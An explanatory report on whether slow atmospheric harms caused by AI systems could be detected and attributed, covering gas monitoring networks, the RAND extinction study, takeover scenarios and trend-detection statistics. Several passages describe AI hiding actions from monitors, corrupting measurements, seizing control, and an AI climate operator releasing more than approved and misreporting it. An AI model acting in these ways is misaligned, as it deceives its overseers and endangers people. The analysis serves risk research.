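# Could slow environmental interventions by AI systems be detected and attributed in time?

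## How slow changes to the atmosphere build up and who measures them

A slow environmental intervention is an action that harms people by changing a planetary system, such as the atmosphere or the oceans, over years or decades. The harm may be intended or only a by-product. In the simplest case, someone releases a substance into the air a little at a time. No single day's release has a noticeable effect, but after ten or twenty years enough has built up to thin the ozone layer, for example, or shift the climate. Before then, people have to notice the rise, find its source and stop the release. No AI system is known to have altered the atmosphere in this way, so evidence about whether people could do this if an AI system were responsible has to come from related fields, above all from the decades scientists have spent measuring the air and looking for the sources of gases that treaties restrict.

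The problem has three parts: detection, attribution and lead time. Detection means showing, at a stated confidence, that a measured quantity has changed by more than natural variation and measurement error explain. Attribution means showing what caused the change. It can stop at the physical cause (a particular gas rather than a volcano, for example), the place, the company or state responsible, or the AI system whose choices led to the release, if there was one. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. Scientists can be quite sure that the concentration of a gas is rising without knowing who is making it, and they can identify the factory too late to prevent most of the damage.

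The question is a little less fanciful at the end of 2026 than it was a few years earlier. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as a web browser, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers run large teams of them. An agent that can send messages and spend money can also hire people and place orders with firms. But nobody has shown an AI system running a chemical works, a mine or a fleet of aircraft without human help. The relevant case is therefore an AI-directed actor, meaning an AI system, or people, firms or machines whose relevant actions an AI system chooses, whatever motive a given threat model assumes.

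### How a small release builds up

The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, holds the air people breathe and extends from the ground to a height of about 10–15 kilometres. The stratosphere lies above it and reaches up to about 50 kilometres. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) reports that the stratosphere contains about 90 percent of the world's ozone, the gas that shields the surface from the Sun's ultraviolet radiation.

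Rain and snow quickly remove substances from the troposphere, but only those that dissolve or react. Many industrial gases do neither, so they accumulate near the ground, spread around the globe on the wind, and drift slowly upwards. *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, an explainer hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes what happens next to gases that contain chlorine or bromine. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks these gases up, and the fragments destroy ozone. Stratospheric air takes several years, on average, to return to the troposphere, and only then can rain remove what is left.

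Scientists measure ozone-depleting gases in parts per trillion. One part per trillion is one molecule of the gas in a trillion molecules of air. NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* puts the 1993 peak in total chlorine entering the stratosphere at 3,660 parts per trillion, or fewer than four chlorine atoms for every billion molecules of air. Even this small amount seriously damaged the ozone layer, because a single chlorine or bromine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it is removed.

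How much of a gas builds up depends on how fast people emit it and how fast nature removes it. The usual measure of removal is the atmospheric lifetime, the average time a substance stays in the air. It is also roughly the time in which 63 percent of a single release disappears. The odd figure comes from exponential decay. If the air loses the same fraction of a gas each year, then after one lifetime a share of 1/e, or 37 percent, remains. Write M for the amount in the air, E for the yearly emission and τ for the lifetime, and the balance is

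change in M per year = E − M/τ

If the emission rate (E) is steady, the amount in the atmosphere (M) rises until losses match releases, which happens at M = E × τ, where τ is the substance's average lifetime. At one tonne a year, a substance that lasts one year never exceeds one tonne, while one that lasts 200 years builds up towards 200 tonnes over centuries.

Suppose that someone emits one tonne a year for twenty years and then stops. The balance gives these amounts still in the air:

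| Lifetime | When the release stops | 10 years later | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 tonne | about 45 grams | nothing measurable |
| 50 years | 16.5 tonnes | 13.5 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes |
| 200 years | 19.0 tonnes | 18.1 tonnes | 14.8 tonnes |

Real gases have lifetimes across this range and beyond it. In NOAA's list, lifetimes run from 12 days for one modern refrigerant to 228 years for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. CFC-11, a refrigerant and foam-blowing gas that governments have banned, has a lifetime of 52 years.

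Particles sit near the top row of the table. According to a 2024 NOAA fact sheet on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, natural processes remove them from the troposphere in a few days and from the stratosphere in a few years. The stratospheric figure is consistent with a lifetime of about one year, where lifetime means the time it takes to remove 63 percent of the particles, since 95 percent would then be gone after three years. In a natural example of such cooling, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulfate particles into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by up to an estimated 0.5°C over the following year.

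Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that an added gas or particle causes, measured in watts per square metre. It is positive for greenhouse gases, which warm the Earth by trapping outgoing heat, and negative for reflective particles, which cool it by sending sunlight back to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, compared with the about 240 that the Earth absorbs from sunlight, averaged over the whole globe and over day and night.

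A particle layer and a long-lived gas pose different problems for anyone trying to stop them. The layer has to be replenished constantly, so its source must keep running, which gives investigators something to look for. Most of the layer is gone within a few years of shutting the source down. If a thick layer had been offsetting a lot of greenhouse warming, that warming would return quickly, an effect climate scientists call termination shock. With a gas that lasts for decades or centuries, shutting down the source only prevents further buildup, and detecting the emissions ten years late leaves ten years of them in the air. Such a gas is easier to find, though, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there.

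### Who measures the air

The most precise record of long-lived gases comes from remote stations far from factories. *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (Western, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes the main network of this kind, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). AGAGE and its predecessors have run since 1978. Seven of its sites, from Svalbard to Tasmania, supply the data for global estimates of 42 gases. An instrument's repeated measurements of the same standard sample agree to within 0.3 to 1 percent for most gases.

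Even a remote station gets some polluted air, which AGAGE filters out statistically. For each day, a program fits a smooth curve to the lowest readings in a 121-day window, subtracts it, and discards readings that are too far above the typical scatter. It then repeats the process on the readings that are left. Their monthly average is the "baseline", which represents well-mixed air. The baseline is well suited to determining whether the global stock of a gas is rising, but it contains very little information about where the gas came from, because mixing has erased most of it.

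AGAGE can also draw on archived air. Since 1978, Australian scientists have filled steel tanks with clean air in Tasmania and stored them, expecting that later instruments would be able to measure things theirs could not. Researchers have since used the tanks to reconstruct the history of gases that nobody was tracking when the air was collected. This helps with detecting slow changes, because a network that starts measuring a gas late can sometimes still recover its earlier history.

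To find the source of emissions, scientists need measurements of the polluted air. A station downwind of an industrial region records spikes when the wind blows from that region, and scientists then use inverse modelling, which draws on wind and transport models, to work back from the spikes to the emissions that would explain them. Each station can provide information only about the regions upwind of it. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising despite a ban under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls ozone-depleting substances. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to one region, but the treaty's scientific panel concluded from the episode that regional monitoring was too sparse to identify the sources of anomalous emissions. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), an account from the World Meteorological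 Organization (WMO), reports that the treaty's member countries began studying the gaps in 2021 and had progressed to pilot projects and funding mechanisms by 2025.

Other instruments measure the ozone layer itself. WMO's network spans 55 countries and has more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer spectrophotometers, which measure from the ground how much ozone is overhead. Ozone recovers so slowly that a small drift in an instrument can be mistaken for a trend. Technicians therefore recalibrate each Brewer every two years and each Dobson every five, aiming to keep accuracy to around 1 to 3 percent over decades.

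Balloons launched from about 50 sites measure ozone at different heights, which surface readings cannot do, but each flight covers only one place at one time. Research aircraft can carry more complicated equipment into the stratosphere and sample its gases and particles directly. NOAA's SABRE project does this, and its detailed observations help correct the models that scientists use to predict the effects of added particles. However, aircraft fly in campaigns, so they do not monitor the stratosphere continuously.

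Satellites come closest to monitoring the atmosphere continuously. Since the late 1970s they have measured ozone over nearly the whole globe, including the oceans and polar regions where ground stations are sparse. But they still depend on those stations. Dulguerov and colleagues explain that scientists check satellite data against ground measurements, and that without this check it would be much harder to tell a real recovery of the ozone layer from a measurement error.

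Detecting slow change in the atmosphere well depends on long, unbroken records, and a gap in one is hard to repair afterwards. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported in September that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, and that WMO warned in the same bulletin that the network of ground stations was shrinking. Forster and Western (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, describe the framework that supports much of the world's climate observation as "under threat". Ozone assessment, however, has widened in scope. The 2026 edition of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, whose full text is due at the end of the year, also covers the effects of deliberately adding reflective particles to the stratosphere.

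### Counting emissions from the air and from the books

There are two ways to estimate how much of a gas the world emits. A bottom-up estimate combines records of how much of a product factories made and how much people used with the share that typically leaks. For a top-down estimate, scientists measure how the gas's concentration in the air changes and calculate what emissions would produce that change.

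AGAGE's top-down method uses a simple model that divides the atmosphere into four bands of latitude with three layers each, making twelve boxes. The model treats a gas as evenly mixed within a box, moves it between boxes at known rates, and removes it by known chemical reactions. An inverse method then finds the emissions that best reproduce the measurements. Because the model has no longitude, it can at best trace emissions to a band of latitude, not to a particular continent.

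The top-down method rearranges the earlier balance to give E = (change in M per year) + M/τ, so an error in the lifetime τ causes an error in the estimated emissions. For a gas whose concentration is steady, using a lifetime that is 10 percent too long makes the estimate about 9 percent too low. Bottom-up estimates depend on the accuracy of the reports used, and they count any unreported source as zero.

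This is why scientists compare the two, as they have done for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Countries that have joined the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol must report and reduce their emissions of it. Dulguerov and colleagues put expected emissions at 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year, based on known sources and the cuts that countries reported. Measurements of the air indicate that emissions in 2023 were about 14,200 tonnes. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, that is only a little over one part per trillion, but the networks can measure it well enough to leave no serious doubt about the excess. Known sources do not account for 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of the total, and the gap has persisted for years.

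Detection has worked for HFC-23, but attribution is still incomplete, even though chemists know which industrial process makes most of the gas. Unreported releases by an AI-directed actor would show up in the same way, as more of a substance in the air than reported emissions explain, provided that someone was already measuring it.

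## What would count as a slow environmental intervention by an AI

A slow environmental intervention counts as an AI's only if an AI system chose the action that does the harm. This excludes nearly all known environmental damage, including well over a century of global warming, because humans chose the actions that caused it. An intervention can still be an AI's if people do the physical work, whether or not they know its purpose.

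Three quite different situations would qualify. In the first, an AI-directed actor secretly releases something into the air to hurt people. In the second, AI systems run much of the economy, and their mines, factories and power stations openly damage the environment as a by-product. In the third, governments approve a project to alter the climate, and the AI system they put in charge steers it wrongly or exceeds its mandate.

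Secrecy matters most in the covert case, where people cannot stop the release until somebody finds it. When an economy of machines pollutes openly, anyone can see where the pollution comes from, and the difficulty is stopping it. With an approved project, everyone knows the operator and what it promised to do, so the task is to notice when it does something else.

### Who has to make the choice

Data centres are a hard case. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites company disclosures in which Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft's had risen 29 percent since 2020, largely because of new AI infrastructure. These emissions add to warming, which harms people, but they do not count as an AI intervention because people decided to build the data centres and buy the electricity. If an AI system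 picked the sites and the power contracts, and managers signed whatever it proposed, the same emissions would count. Instruments would measure the same carbon dioxide in both cases, but the cases differ in whose decisions would have to change for the emissions to fall.

Most research on AI and the environment concerns harm that people choose, or at least accept. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives data centres' energy use and the materials in AI hardware as examples of "environmental harm". Other researchers study the effects of using AI. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) covers applications that increase environmental damage by changing how an industry or a transport system works. Schön and colleagues use the term "systemic environmental risks" for harms that arise as AI becomes part of social, economic and physical infrastructure.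 One of their examples is the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the savings shrink or disappear. These harms don't meet the definition while people make the decisions, but they would gradually become by-product cases as firms handed more of those decisions to machines.

A company that follows an AI's bad advice is an AI-directed actor unless someone who understood the action and had the authority to refuse it actually considered it. A signature alone is weak evidence that this happened. If a plant manager asks a chatbot whether a filter is necessary, gets a wrong answer, thinks it over and removes the filter, the manager made the choice, and the case is ordinary negligence with a new source of bad information. If the firm has instead connected the AI system to its controls and carries out its instructions without review, the AI system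 is making the choices and the firm is an AI-directed actor.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates AI-driven risk, where a system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, from AI-enabled risk, where a person supplies the harmful goal and the system makes that person more capable. Someone who has already decided to pollute and uses AI to plan it is misusing AI, so the case does not count as an intervention by an AI. It does count if a user sets only a broad goal and the AI system chooses to pursue it by an environmental route that the user never considered.

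A party that directs AI for many companies can also make this choice. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which firms delegate decisions to AI. In one version, the firms are divided into equal groups, and the firms in each group share a controller, such as an outside provider, that directs their AI capacity. The controller values its clients' combined income, but also their scores on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the clients want. Diverting AI capacity towards the proxy raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm in the economy. A large controller has some reason to hold back, because many of the firms that would lose income are its own clients.

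The model is about income, but its reasoning also applies to pollution, where it is less reassuring. A controller has this reason for restraint only if the damage falls on its clients, and slow pollution mostly harms other people, many of them not yet born. The AI-directed actor here would be the whole group of firms, although each firm's own records might look normal.

### RAND's case for a deliberate attack

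Few analyses of AI catastrophe consider the atmosphere. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki published a list of broad pathways to catastrophe that includes infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, disinformation and concentrated power. The list has no separate entry for the environment, though they do not present it as complete. The main analysis that does consider the atmosphere is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published in May 2025 at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

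Vermeer set out the reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. Their standard was the death of every human, so a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would not meet it. More than 800,000 people would survive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

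Ordinary climate change does not meet this test. Vermeer argues that if an AI system sped up the warming that people already cause, the survivors would look for places where they could still live, at the poles if necessary. The warming could be one of the worst disasters in history without causing human extinction.

The argument changes with much stronger greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the outgoing heat at the wavelengths where it is most effective, so each further tonne adds less warming than the one before. Some industrial gases absorb heat that would otherwise escape fairly freely, and they can cause thousands of times as much warming per tonne. Vermeer adds that industry can make such gases in bulk and that they last for hundreds or thousands of years. He concludes that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. That is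 less than the world's annual plastic production and roughly 1 percent of its annual carbon dioxide emissions, but thousands of times the unexplained emissions that monitoring networks have already detected. Vermeer's article gives no figure for the resulting warming, so his conclusion rests on the full study.

Of the three scenarios the RAND team studied, this one came closest to disproving its hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news summary that quotes the study at length, reports that the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule it out for pathogens. The team wrote that the gases present "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but admitted that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The team therefore made a stronger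 case that the gases are dangerous than that an AI could produce them.

The team did list what an AI would need. Four requirements apply to all three scenarios, and they named three for the gases in particular. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave a separate list of abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could threaten human survival. The lists overlap a good deal:

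| RAND: needed for any extinction scenario | RAND: needed for the gases | Axios: abilities AI would have to improve |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | The same objective | None, since the list covers abilities and not aims |
| Control over key physical systems | Organising chemical manufacturing on a large scale | Gaining access to real-world systems |
| Persuading or deceiving people, and avoiding detection | Hiding its intent, its actions and their effects | Hiding its actions and evading oversight |
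| Operating without human maintainers | Not on the list | Resisting shutdown, which is only partly the same |

Axios also lists long-term autonomous planning, which a project lasting decades would need throughout. The RAND team may have left independence from humans off the list for the gases because a long-lived gas keeps warming the planet even if no one is running the factories. But Vermeer is firm that an AI lacking any of the four general capabilities would fail.

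The requirement to hide the effects bears most directly on detection. An AI system might conceal an order or mislead a supplier, but the gas would spread around the world and be sampled at stations the system did not control. To keep the gas secret, the system would have to prevent people from measuring it, corrupt the measurements, or persuade people to ignore them.

### If people lose control first

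The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, answered RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The post mainly objects that the RAND team looked for a way to kill everyone directly, when people who seize power rarely kill all their subjects because they only have to break resistance. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's population of 9 million, after which the country surrendered. The post argues that once an AI, or a group of people led by one, is in control, extinction "can be brought about by any means and over any timespan". A comment below the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

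Loss of control has a fairly settled meaning in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. According to Axios, the report concluded that AI systems in early 2026 could not cause this. Axios also pointed to more recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

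The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a large army was already in the country and ready to occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, hire people, and manipulate the media so that the public did not resist. One reader complained that the post still offered no concrete strategy. Another objected that it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction.

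The second reader is right about RAND's question, but the Observatory's order of events matters a great deal for monitoring. RAND's AI has to hide for years while people can still stop it, so an alarm at any time in those years could save them. If people lose control first, the AI has no need to hide. Lead time then ends on the day people can no longer shut the factories down, when the atmosphere might still look normal. In that case, useful warnings would have to come from people watching AI systems rather than the air.

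### Harm that nobody intends

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch (University of California, Berkeley) and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (University of Toronto) describe an accidental scenario, in which nobody has the goal of killing humans. They classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans die according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody intended the killing.

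The scenario begins with companies that use language models for their correspondence. Robots become cheap and then popular, and some countries grant them legal rights, including the right to hold office. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. Before long they make and buy most of what the economy produces, and humans are a minority of consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than growing food. Toxic pollution also rises in some places, because it does not affect the machines. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve within a few years of the end of farming.

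The order of events matters more than the dates. Humans lose their economic and political influence first, and then their environment becomes dangerous to them. Most of the deaths come from the loss of farmland, with pollution as a secondary cause. The scenario still qualifies as a slow environmental intervention, because machines remake much of the Earth's land surface over a period of years and people die as a result. But nobody would need a monitoring network to detect it, because everyone affected could see the solar panels and would know who had put them there.

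RAND and Critch and Tsimerman contradict each other less than they seem to, because they describe different mechanisms and use different standards of harm. RAND describes heating the whole planet with a manufactured gas, while Critch and Tsimerman describe taking away the land that feeds people. If 800,000 people survived, Critch and Tsimerman could still count the event because almost everyone would be dead, but RAND would not call it extinction. The threshold for a slow environmental intervention is much lower than either, so a change that ruined harvests across one continent would qualify.

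The RAND team differs from Critch and Tsimerman over whether people would stop a harm they could see. According to The Sociable, the RAND team reasoned that nobody could carry out extinction-scale geoengineering unintentionally, because it would require hiding actions from human observers. This assumes that observers who noticed would step in. That is reasonable while governments control the factories, but it fails in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where humans notice everything and can't stop it.

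Even machines in full control might choose to spare people, since they could give up very little by doing so. The longest discussion of this point is in the comments on a LessWrong forum post. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI indifferent to humans would use up the energy in living things and in the Sun, killing people as a result. A commenter whom others in the thread call Paul, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation is a more important and more believable danger. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines' expansion by something "more like a month than a year", and that killing humans would gain them perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes they hardly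 care about. Even a very slight preference for human survival would therefore be enough for the machines to spare people.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects industrial expansion to cause human extinction if the AI systems in power have no motive at all to keep people alive. If they do have such a motive, he thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Both estimates are guesses about an economy nobody has seen, and the two men share many assumptions, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the estimates are right.

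The estimates also assume that someone can accept the delay on everyone's behalf. Christiano thinks humanity's most likely cause of death after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. A whole society of machines would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one competitor could lose a large share of what the rivals are fighting over. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario involves similar competition without the fighting. Farmland goes to whoever can make the most money from it, so a machine-run firm that left its fields to human farmers would fall behind one that did not. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument about the present economy, that advanced AI may be far more dangerous in a system that aims at endless growth than in one that aims at enough for everyone within environmental limits. The by-product case therefore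 depends more on whether anything restrains competition between AI systems than on how much they care about people.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively in this way. He replies to Greenblatt that humans would fight back, and that industrialisation could kill them incidentally only if they lost all their power almost instantly. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a sudden takeover leads straight to an industrial explosion. It has less force against Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which humans give up their power over several years, through laws and purchases, before they have any reason to fight. But that scenario requires voters to keep granting rights to robots that are taking their jobs, and it is hard to see why they would.

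### How this differs from gradual disempowerment

The gradual loss of human power is a separate subject with its own literature. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named it "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. In Critch and Tsimerman's summary, humanity might slowly lose control over the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy or culture. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related "accumulative" account of existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation and economic instability, weaken societies until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed.

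Both ideas are about slow damage, and both could involve AI systems that mean no harm, but in one the damage is to institutions. People could lose all influence over their governments while the ozone layer recovered and the climate stayed as it was, and even the most sensitive air-sampling station would not detect the loss. An AI-directed actor could also alter the atmosphere while elections, courts and markets worked normally. Detection would be most useful in that case, because those institutions could act on a warning.

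The two can also happen in sequence, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where disempowerment comes first and leaves people unable to stop the environmental harm. Sienicki and Sienicki usefully require separate evidence for each step in arguments that link events like this, so evidence that institutions are weakening would not show that anyone was about to change the planet.

### When governments approve the project

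The third case involves stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a proposal to cool the Earth by adding reflective particles, or gases that form them, to the stratosphere. It could arise without a hostile AI or a defeated humanity. Whoever ran an SAI programme would have to keep replenishing the particles and deciding how much to add. Governments might well hand that decision to an AI system, which could take in more measurements than a committee and adjust the amount more often.

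Suppose an AI is instructed to hold the average global temperature at a certain level by releasing particles into the atmosphere. It could meet the target exactly while the particles shifted rainfall away from a region that depends on it, because nobody had included rainfall in the instructions. It could mistake a few naturally cool years for the effect of its particles and add too little, then overcorrect. Or it could calculate that the approved amount would miss the target, release more, and report that it had released only the approved amount. The first two are errors within its mandate and the third exceeds it, but all three would change the climate for years in ways nobody had authorised.

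Research on SAI offers little help with this. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, an essay on how such projects might go wrong, criticises projections for showing almost nothing about how the climate would respond to "self-interested, malicious, or competing" deployments. Even exercises with several rival actors tend to assume that everyone follows a "climate logic", when some might seek military or commercial advantage. An AI operator could pose a different problem by strictly following a climate logic other than the one its governments intended.

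Someone would first have to notice a small gap between the cooling that the governments had approved and the cooling that actually occurred, in a climate whose temperature and rainfall vary from year to year anyway. The responsible party would be easy to find, since the operator would be public, but it would be harder to establish whether the AI system, a faulty sensor or a quiet instruction from an official had caused the gap. To avoid termination shock, the governments would probably have to scale back the intervention gradually, and they would need a trustworthy operator to do it.

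## When a slow change can be told apart from natural variation

Ordinary differences between years would at first hide most slow environmental interventions, just as they would hide a small excess of cooling from an approved project. Climate scientists use "signal" for the change they are looking for and "noise" for everything else that affects the measurements, including weather, El Niño, volcanic eruptions and instrument errors. They can't remove all the noise, so they usually keep measuring until the signal stands out from it. The date from which it stands out is called the time of emergence.

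A statistical test for a change can give a false alarm, when noise alone looks like a change, or it can miss a real change. For a given set of data, a stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Many scientists accept a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which is loose for anyone monitoring many things at once. If AGAGE tested each of its 42 gases at that rate, it would average about two false alarms even if none of the gases was changing.

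Noise also tends to persist from one month to the next. A warm month tends to follow another warm month, partly because the oceans hold heat. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it with a number, φ, which is 0 when each month's noise is independent of the last and approaches 1 when the noise barely changes from month to month. Autocorrelation makes trends harder to detect because a natural run of warm months can easily look like the start of a trend.

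### How long a trend takes to detect

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years of monthly data, n*, that people need to detect a steady trend:

n* ≈ [(3.3σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here ω is the trend per year and σ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the monthly noise left after subtracting the normal seasonal cycle. An estimated trend counts as real if it is at least 2 standard errors from zero, which keeps false alarms to about 5 percent. But noise can also make a real trend look smaller than it is, so to pass the test 90 percent of the time, the true trend has to be about 1.3 standard errors beyond that threshold. Adding the 2 and the 1.3 gives the 3.3. The power of 2/3 arises because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(3/2) as the record grows. It shrinks this quickly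 because a longer record has more measurements and also gives the trend more time to separate the end of the record from the beginning.

Suppose that σ is 1 unit, φ is 0.5 and someone is pushing the measured quantity up by 0.25 units a year. The formula gives about 8 years. The table compares this with two slower trends:

| Trend (units a year) | Years to detection | Change by then (units) | Exposure by then (unit-years) |
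|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 0.125 | 13 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 37 | 0.9 | 17 |

Halving the trend delays detection by five years, but the total change by then is smaller, at 1.6 units instead of 2.0. In general, the change at detection is proportional to the cube root of the trend. Slowing a change therefore delays its detection but does not by itself allow a larger change before detection.

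That is only partly reassuring, because some damage depends on how long a change lasts as well as how big it is. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer the longer people live under it, and a warmer ocean keeps melting ice. The last column of the table roughly measures this in unit-years, where one unit-year is a change of one unit lasting one year. By this measure, slower trends do more harm before anyone detects them, though the increase is smaller than the extra years alone would suggest.

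Raising the threshold from 2 standard errors to 3 cuts the false-alarm rate from about 5 percent to 0.3 percent, and in the first example it lengthens the wait only from 8 years to less than 10. Ignoring autocorrelation matters much more, because it makes the expected wait too short. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a trend of 5 percent a decade, in data with monthly noise of 10 percent, takes 23 years to detect if φ is 0.5. Assuming that φ is zero would give an estimate of only 16 years.

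The choice of what to measure, and where, matters even more. Weatherhead and colleagues compared ground-level ozone at 13 stations around the world and found that a change of 5 percent a decade would take about 12 years to detect at the steadiest station and 56 at the noisiest. These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to estimate φ from the data they already have. For the ozone layer over Tateno, Japan, the estimated time to detect a trend of 0.3 percent a year was about 14 years, but if φ were estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years.

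### When slower changes do get further

The cube-root result depends on stable instruments, a fixed baseline and noise that fades quickly. None of these is guaranteed.

Instruments are the most familiar problem. If a station replaces one halfway through a record and nobody knows how the two compare, the readings may jump by an unknown amount, and detecting a trend takes about 50 percent longer. In the first example, that means more than 12 years instead of 8. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while avoids most of this delay. A slow drift in an instrument is worse, and Weatherhead and colleagues warn that their treatment of sudden jumps does not apply to it. A steady drift has the same shape as a steady trend, so extra years of data from that instrument do not help to separate them. A change slower than the drift could continue indefinitely without being detected in that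 record. Stations can guard against drift by recalibrating their instruments regularly, as the ozone stations do.

Weather services periodically update the baseline they call "normal", which makes sense for forecasts but hides slow change. If people compared each year with the average of the previous ten, a steady rise of 0.125 units a year would always look like about 0.7 units above normal, however large the total rise became. A fixed baseline would reveal the full change in a quantity that would otherwise stay level. But the climate is already warming, so anyone looking for an additional cause has to compare observations with an estimate of what would have happened without it, and that estimate also has errors.

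Natural disturbances may last longer than the formula accounts for. With φ at 0.5, less than 2 percent of a disturbance is left after six months, but real climate records also contain slow natural swings that last for decades. In the extreme case, a random walk, each month's disturbance stays in the record permanently. The wait for detection is then inversely proportional to the square of the trend, so halving the trend makes the wait four times as long and doubles the change that builds up before the alarm. Most climate records probably lie between these cases, so the advantage of catching slow changes at a smaller size may be weaker than it appears in the table, and in the worst records it reverses.

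Finally, the climate system may have thresholds beyond which a change continues by itself. If an ice sheet started to retreat irreversibly at 1.5 units, the alarms at 2.0 and 1.6 units would both come too late to prevent the retreat, even though the second overshoots by less.

### Matching a change to its cause

A trend test can show that something is changing but not why. To find the physical cause, climate scientists use fingerprinting, which works because different causes change the climate in different patterns. For example, carbon dioxide warms the troposphere and cools the stratosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would warm both. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that the carbon dioxide pattern can be identified with high confidence in satellite data, and they reject a recent claim to the contrary by the US Department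 of Energy.

In its simplest form, fingerprinting is a regression:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

The observations are y, which might be the temperature of several regions over twenty years. Each x is the pattern that a climate model predicts from one possible cause, such as greenhouse gases or a volcano, and the regression finds the multiples of these patterns, β, that together fit the observations best. *Human influence on sub-regional surface air temperature change over India* states the usual rule, which counts a cause as detected if its β is significantly greater than zero, and attributes the change to it if β is also consistent with one, meaning that the effect is about as large as the model predicted. A β of 0.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.1 to 0.7, would mean that the pattern was detected but was weaker than predicted.

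This works only if the models get the shape of each pattern roughly right, since the regression can correct a pattern's size but not its shape. The effects of the different causes also have to add up without altering one another much, and the models' natural variation has to resemble the variation in the real climate. If two causes have nearly the same pattern, the regression cannot determine how much of the change each one produced. Two organisations adding the same particles at the same latitude would produce the same fingerprint, so the method can identify a physical cause but not the party responsible.

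The list of causes matters most for an intervention that nobody expects. A cause missing from the list has no β of its own, so the analysis attributes some of its effect to whichever listed cause resembles it most and leaves the rest in the noise. Researchers check whether this leftover noise is larger than the natural variation in their models. If it is, they have a reason to look for a missing cause, but little indication of what it is.

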